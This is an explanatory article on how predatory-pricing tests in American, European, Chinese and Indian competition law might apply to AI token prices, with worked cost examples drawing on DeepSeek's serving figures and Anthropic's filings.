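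In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each for contract work. Weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to federal agencies for $1 a year, so in that case the companies were subsidising the government.

A loan guarantee could do more. If it cut the interest rate on $10 billion of data-centre borrowing by two percentage points, it would save $200 million a year. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for such borrowing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Lenders may still expect a government rescue, which would lower the interest they charge even if no guarantee is announced.

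State tax breaks reduce costs more directly. Virginia, a centre of the industry, has long exempted qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers. If the tax rate is 6% and servers make up 60% of the cost of a token, the exemption lowers that cost by about 3.4%. That is about half the effect of the Chinese electricity discount in the earlier example.

Gulf states have mainly bought shares in AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025, both alongside private investors. This money lets the companies bear losses for longer but gives them no direct reason to charge less. Saudi Arabia's $1.5 billion commitment in February 2025 to Groq, an American maker of inference chips, could affect prices more directly because it was for equipment that runs AI models. It would lower prices only if Saudi Arabia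 accepted less than a commercial return.

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, but it will take years to make tokens cheaper. Small companies can already use European public supercomputers free of charge for some projects, which lowers the cost of training. The French state bank Bpifrance holds shares in the Paris developer Mistral, but private investors led Mistral's large funding rounds in 2024 and 2025.

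### What the subsidy per token might be

No public record shows the subsidy per token for any of these companies. Vouchers from the three Chinese cities average a fraction of a cent per million tokens, and a large electricity discount might cut the cost of serving those tokens by several per cent. Neither is nearly large enough to explain a fourfold price gap. Cheap rents at state-owned computing centres could be worth more, but nobody has published what DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot pays. The evidence therefore suggests that efficiency and rivalry are the larger causes, and that state money helps keep the rivals in business.

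For one developer, the calculation would be simple. If it received 500 million yuan a year in discounts tied to inference and served 10 trillion tokens a day, the subsidy would be 0.14 yuan, or about 2 US cents, per million tokens. Checking it would take:

- the developer's rental contracts with state-owned computing centres, and the centres' own costs
- electricity bills for the data centres that serve its models, with the standard tariff for comparison
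- vouchers redeemed, by recipient and by use, with training separate from inference
- a full list of government grants, including any deducted from expenses
- interest rates on loans from state banks, and the terms on which state investors bought shares
- the number of tokens served, including free use

Zhipu's auditors will have seen many of its contracts and grants. The local governments and state companies that own the computing centres hold the records for those centres.

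## The costs that courts and regulators compare prices with

In predation cases, courts and regulators compare a company's prices with its own costs, and the result depends heavily on which costs they count. For example, the developer with the $100 million model charged more than its average variable cost (AVC) but less than its average total cost (ATC). The amount of subsidy in a price rarely decides a case.

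### Areeda and Turner's proposal

Until the mid-1970s, American courts had no agreed cost test for predatory pricing and often relied on evidence that a company meant to hurt a rival. In 1975, Harvard law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed a test that started from marginal cost in *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*. A company that sells a unit for less than its marginal cost loses money on it and uses up resources worth more than the buyer pays. A price at or above marginal cost covers the cost of making the unit, so it mainly threatens less efficient rivals.

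They rejected ATC as the threshold because healthy companies often sell below it. Suppose a factory has an ATC of $10, an extra unit costs $4 to make, and weak demand has pushed the market price down to $7. Each sale still contributes $3 towards the fixed costs. If selling below $10 were banned, the company would lose those sales, and its customers would have to pay more or go without.

Company accounts don't show marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner used average variable cost (AVC) as a stand-in. Under their rule, a monopolist's price is unlawful if it is below the AVC that the company could reasonably expect, and lawful otherwise.

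Average variable cost (AVC) is a poor substitute for marginal cost when a company is short of capacity. If ten units cost $40 to make and an eleventh costs $15 because staff have to work overtime, AVC is $5 and marginal cost is $15. A price of $6 passes the AVC test even though the company loses $9 on the eleventh unit.

Economists also objected to the focus on the short run. F. M. Scherer argued in 1976 that a price above marginal cost can keep out an equally efficient newcomer, which still has to pay for its plant. Oliver Williamson added in 1977 that a monopolist could prepare for entry by building spare capacity, so that its marginal cost would be low when a rival arrived. These objections are especially strong for AI. A developer with an AVC of $1 per million tokens could charge $1.01, and no newcomer, however efficient, could expect to recover the cost of training a competing model.

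### Four measures of cost

Suppose a company sells 100 million units of a service a year. Its annual costs are $400 million for electricity and other inputs that vary with output, $100 million for servers that it wouldn't need without the service, $400 million as this year's share of earlier development costs, and $100 million as the service's share of head office costs that the company would pay anyway. The definitions below follow the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026).

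| Measure | What it includes | Cost per unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variable cost (AVC) | Costs that vary with the quantity produced | $4 | All fixed costs, even those of capacity bought for a price war |
| Average avoidable cost (AAC) | Costs that the company could have avoided or recovered by not producing the output in question | $5 | Costs already sunk, such as earlier development |
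| Long-run average incremental cost (LRAIC) | All costs that the product causes over its life, including sunk costs and the cost of capital | $9 | Common costs that the company would pay without the product |
| Average total cost (ATC) | All fixed and variable costs, including a share of common costs | $10 | No recorded cost, but the share of common costs depends on an accounting choice |

A company with only one product has no common costs, so its LRAIC and ATC are the same. In a company with several products, accountants may label a cost as common even though part of it would disappear if the company dropped one product. LRAIC includes that part, so if $30 million of the head office costs exist only because of this service, its LRAIC is $9.30.

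AAC depends on which units are counted. The $5 figure covers all 100 million units. If the company bought the servers to supply an extra 20 million units during a price war, an investigator could calculate AAC for those units alone. They would cost $80 million in variable inputs and $100 million in servers, or $9 each.

Whether a cost is fixed or variable also depends on the period considered. A data centre owner can't change its stock of chips in a week, but over two years it can buy more or sell some. The Commission therefore treats more costs as variable when it examines a longer period or a larger change in output.

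### The American rule: cost and recoupment

The US Supreme Court set the current federal test in 1993, in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. Liggett, later renamed Brooke Group, had begun selling unbranded cigarettes in 1980 for about 30% less than branded ones. Brown & Williamson, which had roughly 12% of the cigarette market, introduced its own version in 1984 and offered wholesalers large rebates. Liggett said that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices. A jury awarded Liggett damages of $148.8 million after trebling, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

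The Court accepted that a jury could reasonably find that Brown & Williamson had priced below cost for 18 months. But the company could have recovered its losses only if the other cigarette makers had also raised their prices without an agreement to do so, and the Court found too little evidence that this was likely.

A plaintiff suing under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation and attempts at it, therefore has to prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller had a dangerous probability of recouping its losses. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, buyers enjoy the low price without paying higher prices later. It called unsuccessful predation "in general a boon to consumers", even though a particular rival may suffer.

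Both sides in the case had accepted AVC, so the Court did not decide which measure was appropriate. Lower courts have mostly used AVC or something close to it. In 1981, the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that a plaintiff could try to prove that prices between AVC and ATC were predatory. The Justice Department recommended AAC in a 2008 report on monopolies but withdrew the report the following year.

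Plaintiffs have very rarely won since 1993, and critics mostly blame the recoupment requirement. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that a platform can recover its losses through other products or over many years, where a court is unlikely to look. Uber's early investors did not need recoupment, because later investors bought their shares. A state that funds cheap AI services indefinitely does not need it either. Under the federal test, the company it funds would be safe from a predation claim however many rivals it drove out, because it would never raise its price.

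California came close to dropping the requirement in 2026. Earlier versions of AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, would have let a claim proceed without proof of likely recoupment, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 30 September, and it extends the state's antitrust law to monopolisation by a single company from 1 January 2027. ICLE (2026), a research centre that opposed the bill, warned that courts would punish lawful conduct more often and so deter investment and innovation.

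The state senate then narrowed the bill. Only the state attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the new provisions, and they must prove that the company has substantial market power. The enacted law describes federal antitrust decisions as instructive at most. Under that wording, a California court would not have to require recoupment, though it could still find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive.

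### The European rule: cost and plan

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. According to the law firm Hausfeld's *As-Efficient Competitors*, the Court of Justice first applied a price-cost test in 1991, in a case against the chemical company AKZO, which had cut its prices to retaliate against a competitor's attempt to expand. The European Commission built on that test in the Guidelines it adopted on 3 September 2026. They replace its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities, according to the Commission's page *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026).

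The Commission sorts a dominant company's prices into three bands:

- Below AVC, the price is predatory.
- Between AVC and ATC, it is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.
- Above ATC, it is not predatory.

The Commission may use average avoidable cost instead of average variable cost as the lower limit, and long-run average incremental cost instead of average total cost as the upper one. It doesn't have to show that the low prices covered any particular share of the market or that the company could recoup its losses, though it may take possible recoupment into account.

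The Court of Justice justified the rule for the lowest price band by reasoning that a dominant company loses money on every sale at those prices, so its only purpose can be to eliminate competitors. That inference is weaker for a state-owned company that mainly wants revenue, but such a company would still break the rule if it were dominant and charged those prices.

Emails, minutes or threats to competitors can prove a plan. The Commission can also infer one from how long the below-cost sales last, how large they are, whether they target particular customers and how important that part of the market is. Targeting makes predation cheaper. In the example, selling all 100 million units at $3.50 would lose $150 million a year measured against AAC, while selling only 10 million at that price to a rival's key customers would lose $15 million. This weakens McGee's argument that a predator with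 most of the market must lose far more than its victims.

### Which prices, which costs and which period

Averaging a company's prices across all its sales can hide targeted discounts that are below cost. If the company sells 10 million units at $3.50 and the other 90 million at $11, its average price is $10.25, which is above average total cost (ATC). The discounted units alone are priced below average variable cost (AVC). The Commission can test all the sales together or the discounted units separately, depending on the case.

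The test normally uses the dominant company's own accounts, because a company knows its own costs and can check whether it is obeying the law. This could favour a state-backed company. If a state-owned computing centre rents chips to a developer at a loss, the developer's accounts show only the low rent. Unless the Commission adjusted that figure, the subsidy would make the developer's price look higher relative to its costs.

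The Commission may also count an opportunity cost, which is the profit a company gives up by not putting something to its best alternative use. It wants clear evidence that the company would otherwise have sold the product at a profit in another market. Suppose the company's AVC is $4 per unit and it charges $4.50, but buyers in another market would have paid $7. Adding the lost profit of $3 raises the cost to $7, so the price is above AVC but $2.50 below this higher cost.

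When a service has two groups of users, an investigator may count the revenue and costs from both, so a free chatbot that advertisers pay for isn't necessarily priced below cost.

The reference period, over which the investigator compares prices with costs, should fit how often the company sets prices and when it competes for customers. Development costs make the choice of period important, because companies often charge the most for a product when it is new. Suppose a product sells 50 million units a year for two years, at $11 in the first year and $7 in the second. Developing the product cost $400 million, and each unit has an avoidable cost of $5.

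| How the investigator spreads the $400 million | LRAIC in year 1 (price $11) | LRAIC in year 2 (price $7) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all units | $9 | $9 |
| In proportion to each year's margin over avoidable cost | $11 | $7 |

The product breaks even over its life, but the first method puts its second-year price $2 below cost. The Commission has used methods that allow for such changes over a product's life, including in its case against the chipmaker Qualcomm. It also explains that LRAIC can account for what an equally efficient competitor must spend to enter a market with high research costs and very low variable costs. LRAIC therefore largely meets Scherer's objection and is the natural upper benchmark for AI models.

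### What changed after the 2024 draft

The European Commission's draft guidelines of August 2024 allowed that a price above average total cost (ATC) could be abusive in specific circumstances. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta argued in *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses* (2024) that prices above long-run average incremental cost (LRAIC) or ATC should always be lawful. They wrote that a dominant company has to sacrifice profit to exclude a rival through predatory pricing, so comparing its price with its costs is informative. They accepted that driving out a less efficient competitor can sometimes harm consumers, but thought that a rule against above-cost prices would deter too many ordinary price cuts and force companies to guess their rivals' costs. The consultancy Oxera's *EC Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuse under Article 102* (2024) also asked for a safe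 harbour for above-cost prices.

They got most of what they wanted on this point, since the final text rules out predation above ATC. It doesn't give the same assurance for every price above LRAIC. At $9.50, the company in the example would cover all the costs of the service itself but not the service's full share of head office costs. That price would be safe if the Commission used LRAIC, but open to challenge under ATC if there were a plan to exclude rivals.

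Because of the safe harbour, a cost test using any of the four measures can't stop a company from driving out rivals with prices above its own costs, as the established companies did in the Hamburg experiment.

To establish harm, the European Commission's draft guidelines relied heavily on presumptions that certain practices exclude rivals. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes a general retreat from that approach, but the Commission retreated little on predatory pricing. In the draft, it presumed that a predatory price could exclude rivals and offered to assess evidence to the contrary. In the final text, it treats proof of a predatory price as enough to show that competition has been distorted, and adds that EU courts have never upheld a dominant company's claim to the contrary.

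A company can still try to justify its conduct. Selling off obsolete stock below cost may be legitimate, but merely matching a smaller rival's price is not. White & Case note that contributing to the European Union's resilience can count as a public interest objective. A dominant European AI developer might use that argument to defend prices that kept a domestic supplier in business, though it would have to show that those prices were necessary and proportionate. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that the Commission still has considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful.

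### Four prices under two laws

Suppose the company in the example has enough market power for both laws to apply. Its average variable cost is $4, its average avoidable cost $5, its long-run average incremental cost $9 and its average total cost $10.

| Price | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | Below cost on every measure, but unlawful only with a dangerous probability of recoupment | Predatory without proof of a plan |
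| $4.50 | Lawful if the court uses AVC. If it uses AAC, the result depends on recoupment | Predatory if part of a plan. No proof of a plan needed if the Commission uses AAC as the lower limit |
| $8 | Lawful if the court uses AVC or AAC. A court that allows claims up to ATC would also require recoupment | Predatory if part of a plan |
| $11 | Lawful | Not predatory |

American and European law differ most at $3.50. Suppose the company charges that price for a year and loses $150 million, measured against AAC. If its only rival leaves and the company can then charge $12 instead of a competitive $10 for two years, it gains $400 million, ignoring interest and any fall in sales. A plaintiff who could show that this was likely might win in an American court. If new rivals would arrive as soon as the price passed $10, the company would recover nothing and the American claim would fail. European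 law would treat the price as predatory in both cases.

At a price of $8, European and American law differ mainly in what evidence matters. An internal memo setting out a plan to bankrupt a competitor could determine the outcome of a European case, but it would make no difference in an American court that used average variable cost (AVC).

### China and India

China regulates below-cost sales through several laws, some of which apply to companies with little market power. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a dominant company from selling below cost without a justified reason. Under rules from 2023, the competition regulator focuses on whether the price is below AVC. Justified reasons include clearing perishable or surplus stock and promoting a new product for a reasonable period. Of the four prices in the example, only $3.50 would be below AVC, and the company might be able to justify it as a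 launch promotion.

The Pricing Law of 1997 forbids companies, whether dominant or not, to sell below cost in order to squeeze out competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions for goods such as fresh or surplus stock. Government rules from 1999 count administration, finance and sales expenses as well as production costs, much as the 2026 guidelines for carmakers do. A price of $8 could therefore be lawful under the Anti-Monopoly Law but below cost under the Pricing Law, although the authorities would still have to show that the company set it for one of the forbidden purposes. In July 2025 the government published a draft amendment to define below-cost dumping more precisely, as part of its campaign against ruinous price competition.

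The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, bars a platform from forcing its merchants to sell below cost under its pricing rules. This could apply to a cloud marketplace that made outside developers discount their models, but not to a developer that chose to cut its own prices.

In India, a dominant company's price is predatory if it is below cost and is meant to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. Purpose is therefore part of the definition even when the price is below AVC, where it is presumed under European law. In May 2025 the Competition Commission of India replaced its 2009 cost regulations. It kept AVC as the usual measure, but it can use AAC, LRAIC or ATC in a particular case if it gives written reasons. Depending on the measure, the company charging $8 is pricing at twice its cost or a fifth below it, and it may not learn which measure applies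 until after it has set the price.

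## What it costs to supply an AI service

A cost test requires a cost per token, which AI companies rarely publish. Outsiders can estimate it from the price and speed of the hardware, then check the estimate against what other companies charge to run the same model. Company accounts also help, but they combine the cost of serving customers with many other costs.

### From a server to a million tokens

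The cost of running a finished model is

serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour, including electricity, and can produce 10,000 tokens a second. That is 36 million tokens an hour, so at full load a million tokens cost $0.56. But customers don't arrive evenly through the day. If the server averages 40% of its maximum output, it produces 14.4 million tokens an hour, and the cost per million rises to $1.39.

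If the model cost $300 million to train and the provider sells 200 trillion tokens from it before a newer model replaces it, training adds $1.50 per million tokens. This brings the total at 40% use to $2.89.

| Price per million tokens | Server at full load | Server at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Covers serving ($0.56) but not training | Below serving cost ($1.39) |
| $2 | Covers serving, and falls 6 cents short of covering training too | Covers serving but not training |
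| $3 | Covers both ($2.06) | Covers both ($2.89) |

For a developer that rents servers by the hour, serving cost is close to average variable cost (AVC). A price of $1 therefore passes an AVC test only when the servers are more than 56% busy. A price cut can also lower the serving cost by attracting customers. If charging $1 raises use from 40% to 60%, the serving cost falls to $0.93 and the price covers it. A fair test uses the serving cost at the level of use that the developer could reasonably expect when it set the price.

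At $2 and 40% use, the developer keeps 61 cents per million tokens after serving costs. It would have to sell about 490 trillion tokens, not 200 trillion, to earn back the $300 million.

Use varies widely between companies. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports estimates from the bank UBS that the industry uses 40 to 50% of its GPU capacity, while leading Chinese providers use more than 70%. In the example, going from 45% to 70% would cut the serving cost from $1.23 to $0.79. (GPU use isn't quite the same as the share of maximum token output, so this is only a rough guide.)

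Faster replies also cost more to supply, because a server handles many requests at once and each reply slows down as more requests share the chips. The server in the example might give 200 customers 50 tokens a second each, for a total of 10,000, or give 40 customers 100 tokens a second each, for a total of only 4,000. At the faster speed, a million tokens cost $1.39 even though the server is fully busy. A slow overnight service can therefore be much cheaper to supply than a fast one using the same model.

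### One day at DeepSeek

In March 2025 DeepSeek published enough data to work out what it cost to supply its tokens over one day. It used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens.

A server reads a request much faster than it writes a reply, because it processes the tokens of a request together but produces a reply one token at a time. Each of DeepSeek's servers handled about 73,700 input tokens a second (including cached ones) or 14,800 output tokens a second. The formula gives a cost of about 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. DeepSeek was charging $2.19 per million output tokens for R1.

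If customers had paid R1's full prices for everything, the day's revenue would have been $562,027 and the gross margin 84.5%. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because V3, the other model it was serving, was cheaper, use through the website and app was free, and it offered discounts at night. Even 15.5% of the $562,027 would have covered the cost of the servers.

Using the average of 227 servers makes the result look slightly better than it is. DeepSeek used 278 at the busiest time and moved some to research and training at night. A company with no other use for its idle servers would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, which would have cost $106,752 and reduced the theoretical margin to 81%.

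These figures are old and leave out staff, research and training. But they show that a price far below an American rival's could still be several times the cost of serving the model.

### Renting, leasing and owning

A company that owns the $20-an-hour server has a much lower AVC than one that rents it. If electricity and upkeep come to $3 an hour, the owner's AVC per million tokens is $0.08 at full load and about $0.21 at 40% use, assuming that an idle server costs as much to run as a busy one. A price of $1 easily passes the AVC test at both levels of use. Average avoidable cost (AAC) also includes whatever the owner could have recovered by selling the server or renting it out.

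Large developers often have long contracts instead. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not anyone buys the seats. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven Anthropic computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion and finds that 70% of that value is non-cancellable. By contrast, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period.

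These terms make a large difference to AAC. In a six-month price war, Anthropic could have given up the SpaceX capacity halfway through, but would have had to keep paying for the non-cancellable capacity. An investigator who left out all committed payments would find a very low AAC, and almost any price would be above it. Leaving them out would be wrong if the company could have sublet the capacity, or if it had signed the contract to supply the extra sales in the price war. The date of the contract and the forecasts behind it would be important evidence.

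Accounting also complicates the distinction between running and fixed costs. Anthropic used to buy mainly computing services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and will spread the cost over time. A chip that does the same work for the same money can therefore look like a running cost under the old arrangement and a fixed cost under the new one.

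### How to count training

AVC and AAC leave out the sunk cost of training, while long-run average incremental cost (LRAIC) includes it. Before training begins, though, the developer can still avoid the entire cost. Suppose a company spends $300 million training a model only so that it can sell it for $1 until a rival closes. The $300 million is part of what the company sacrificed to exclude the rival. If it would have trained the model anyway, the training cost is not evidence of its motive.

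Training is also a recurring cost, because a developer that stops training will soon have nothing competitive to sell. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of this is estimated to have gone to serving customers. On that estimate, at least $5.9 billion went to research and development, including training, which is more than a third of the company's revenue in the same six months. A private developer whose prices cover only serving costs could keep passing an average variable cost (AVC) test until it ran out of money.

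LRAIC spreads the cost of training over a model's life, which is hard to predict. If the model in the example sells 20 trillion tokens a month, its average cost per token depends heavily on when a better model comes out.

| Months before replacement | Training cost per million tokens | Training plus serving at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.00 | $4.39 |
| 10 | $1.50 | $2.89 |
| 20 | $0.75 | $2.14 |

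A developer might reasonably expect a model to last ten months, charge $3, and then lose its customers after five months because a rival released a better model. Over that shorter life, it would have sold every token below LRAIC without intending to. The relevant life is therefore the one the developer expected when it set the price, supported if possible by how long its earlier models lasted.

Some training costs belong to more than one model, because developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose the small model costs $10 million to train, the large one cost $300 million, and the developer sells 200 trillion tokens from the small one. If the developer counts only the small model's own training cost, training adds 5 cents to the cost of each million tokens. If it also counts half the large model's training cost, training adds 80 cents. The choice matters most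 for the cheapest models, because 80 cents can easily exceed their price per million tokens. A developer that would have trained the large model anyway has a good argument for the lower figure.

### Discounted chips and scarce chips

The rent a developer pays for chips may not reflect their market price. Axios noted that AI companies get discounted computing through partnerships, and that Microsoft reportedly supplied OpenAI at below-market rates. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. If Microsoft charged $15 an hour for a server that others rent for $20, OpenAI's serving cost at 40% use would be $1.04 at the discounted rate and $1.39 at the market rate. A price of $1.20 would be above the discounted cost but below the market-rate cost.

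Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025, including 81% of its cost of revenue (the costs accountants attribute directly to sales). If a bill of $17 billion reflected a 20% discount, for example, the same services would have cost about $21 billion at market rates.

A start-up can pay for cloud credits with shares. Suppose a cloud company gives a start-up $100 million of credits in return for shares worth $80 million. The credits look free in the start-up's computing budget, but its owners have given up $80 million of shares for them, so the real discount is 20%.

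Suppliers can also lower a developer's costs by taking on risk. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. If that promise cut the cost of financing the chips by one percentage point, it would be worth up to $630 million a year. A government guarantee could have the same effect on Anthropic's costs, but Broadcom, unlike a government, sells the chips and can expect to be paid for the risk through those sales.

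When chips are scarce, a developer's average serving cost can understate the cost of serving new customers. In the third quarter of 2026, about half of Anthropic's spending on computing was under short-term commitments, at rates significantly above those in its long-term contracts. Suppose half of a developer's servers cost $20 an hour and the other half, rented at short notice, cost $30. At 40% use, its average serving cost is $1.74 per million tokens, but serving new customers requires more $30 servers, which brings the cost of additional tokens to $2.08 per million. A price of $1.90 passes the AVC test even though the developer loses 18 cents on each additional million tokens.

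An investigator could go further and value all the servers at $30, because the developer could have rented out the cheaper ones at that rate. Chips have an active rental market, so this opportunity cost is easier to prove than in most industries. But the investigator would then be treating a developer that signed a good contract early as if it had paid the later, higher price, which could stop the developer from passing the saving on to customers. Opportunity cost is more useful for investigating why a company chose a price than for setting the lowest price it may charge.

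### Cached text, flat fees and free users

The same price can look ruinous or generous to the supplier, depending on whether cached tokens are counted. The coding agent's step described at the start, with 95,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new ones and a reply of 1,000, cost about 1.5 cents on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That is 15 cents per million tokens if all 101,000 are counted, but $2.50 per million if only the 6,000 that the servers had to process or write are counted.

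If the serving cost is $1.39 per million newly processed tokens, only the second figure should be compared with it. Comparing it with the first would show a huge loss that doesn't exist. Keeping cached text also costs money because it uses memory or storage, so the best method is to calculate a separate cost for each kind of token. In DeepSeek's 2025 figures, 56% of input tokens came from the cache. The proportion can be far higher in an agent's work.

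Flat subscriptions have no price per token. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, serving costs $1.39 per million tokens, and light users consume 2 million tokens a month while heavy users consume 40 million. A light user then costs $2.78 a month to serve and a heavy user about $56. With nine light users and one heavy user, the plan brings in $200 and costs $81 to serve, a margin of 60%. The margin falls to 7% with seven light users and three heavy ones, and the plan loses money with six and four.

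Axios wrote that a developer effectively loses money on every complex query. That may be true for a heavy subscriber whose earlier queries have already cost as much as the fee, but not necessarily for an API customer, who pays for each token. Because everyone on a plan pays the same fee, the natural test for below-cost pricing is whether the plan's total revenue covers its total cost. A separate test makes sense if the company created the plan to attract a rival's heaviest users.

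Sellers limit the problem with caps and tiers. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives the example of Anthropic's plans, which run from $20 a month to $200 for Max 20x. If Max 20x allows 20 times as much use as the $20 plan, subscribers who use their full allowance pay half as much per token on it. The pricing model behind the article, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, predicts this kind of discount from a company that simply wants to maximise profit, so a low price per token for heavy users is weak evidence of predation.

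Real figures for average spending per customer are hard to find, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that customers spending at least $100,000 over twelve months contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest. The smaller customers therefore paid an average of about $230 each over the year, or $19 a month. That would pay for serving nearly 14 million tokens a month at the illustrative $1.39 per million. Many of these customers will have joined partway through the year, so the average for an active month was probably higher.

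Free users cost money to serve but bring in no direct revenue. If the plan with nine light users and one heavy one also attracts 50 free users who consume half a million tokens each, they add $35 of cost and reduce the margin from 60% to 42%. An accountant might instead count the $35 as marketing, since some free users will later subscribe, and leave the margin at 60%, so two companies with identical finances could report different margins. For a cost test, the label matters less than whether the company expects enough free users to subscribe or attract advertising.

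### What other hosts charge

Open weights allow a check on the developer's pricing that few industries have, because other companies can host and sell the same model. An unsubsidised host doesn't pay for training, but over time it must charge at least its own serving cost. If several such hosts keep selling a model for less than the developer does, the developer is probably covering its serving cost too.

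Before DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, an outside host sold V4-Flash for about 36% less than DeepSeek for both new input and output. If the host was breaking even and DeepSeek had the same costs, DeepSeek's margin on those tokens would have been about 36%. That falls within the 20 to 40% that UBS estimates for Chinese API providers, according to Li. It is well below the 82.9% reported for DeepSeek, but that figure may count only equipment costs, and DeepSeek may serve its own model more cheaply than anyone else can.

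Hosting prices can mislead in either direction.

| Situation | The host's price compared with the developer's serving cost |
|---|---|
| The host has fewer customers, so its servers are idle more often | Too high |
| The host has no close competitor and charges a wide margin | Too high |
| The host runs a compressed version of the model that gives worse answers | Too low |
| The host pays less for its chips or electricity | Too low |
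| The host sells at a loss to win customers or fill idle servers | Too low |

Competition between hosts doesn't remove the margin. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example of two sellers whose costs are 1 cent and 4 cents per token. The lower-cost seller can win the customer by charging slightly less than 4 cents, so its price is about four times its cost.

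In one proposed auction, sellers bid for each request and the winner receives roughly the second-lowest bid. In tests with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and general questions, the price was close to the winner's cost for some tasks and well above it for others. The cheapest host's price may therefore reflect the second-cheapest host's costs more than the cheapest host's own.

Chip prices make a foreign host's price a less reliable guide to costs when the developer is Chinese. In 2026 a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost more than five times as much in China as in most other countries. If hardware accounts for $15 of the illustrative $20 an hour, a developer paying five times as much for it would have a cost of $80 an hour, or $5.56 per million tokens at 40% use, compared with $1.39 for a host in Europe. Chinese developers also use older and domestic chips, so the real gap could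 be much smaller. But a low hosting price abroad mainly shows that the model is cheap to run on chips bought abroad, and can't show that DeepSeek could cheaply supply another million tokens from Beijing at a busy hour.

The best benchmark would be the typical price several hosts charge over a few months for the same version of the model at a similar speed, with tests of answer quality to detect compression. Prices for cached text would have to be compared separately, because the host that undercut DeepSeek on V4-Flash charged far more for cached text and could have been more expensive for a coding agent.

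No such check exists for Claude or the GPT models, because nobody else can host them independently. Their developers sell them through cloud companies but keep control of the weights. An open-weight model of similar quality is some evidence of what is technically possible, but it may be much smaller or larger than the closed one.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any leading American developer, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Its amended filing of 2 November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing the loss to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The donation charge is unrelated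 to the price of a token, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the quarter, or 58% of revenue. Sacra warns that this figure doesn't establish a gross margin, because it includes spending on more than customer requests. But even if all $9.9 billion had gone on serving customers, revenue would have exceeded it by $7.1 billion.

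Fees to cloud companies reduce that figure. Anthropic makes more than 40% of its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its revenue includes the share they keep. If they kept a quarter of the money from 40% of sales, the fees would be $1.7 billion, leaving $5.4 billion, so on average Anthropic was charging customers more than it cost to serve them.

The margin was probably wide. If less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on computing in the first half of the year went to serving customers, that computing cost under $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. This implies a margin of at least 82% before cloud fees and other selling costs. Individual plans or products could still lose money even with an average this high.

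TSE suggested in March 2026 that charging developers a simple price per token, with no volume discounts, was a sign of putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Anthropic's serving margin counts against this reading, because it suggests that the profit on each token was already substantial. Some of Anthropic's large customers also pay less than the advertised price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that cheaper new models and contractual discounts together took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

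Accounts from a year earlier would have been much less informative. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic took in about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, compared with $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. When revenue covers less than half the computing bill, only a breakdown of that bill can show whether the company is losing money on every token or making a healthy margin on tokens and spending several times as much on research.

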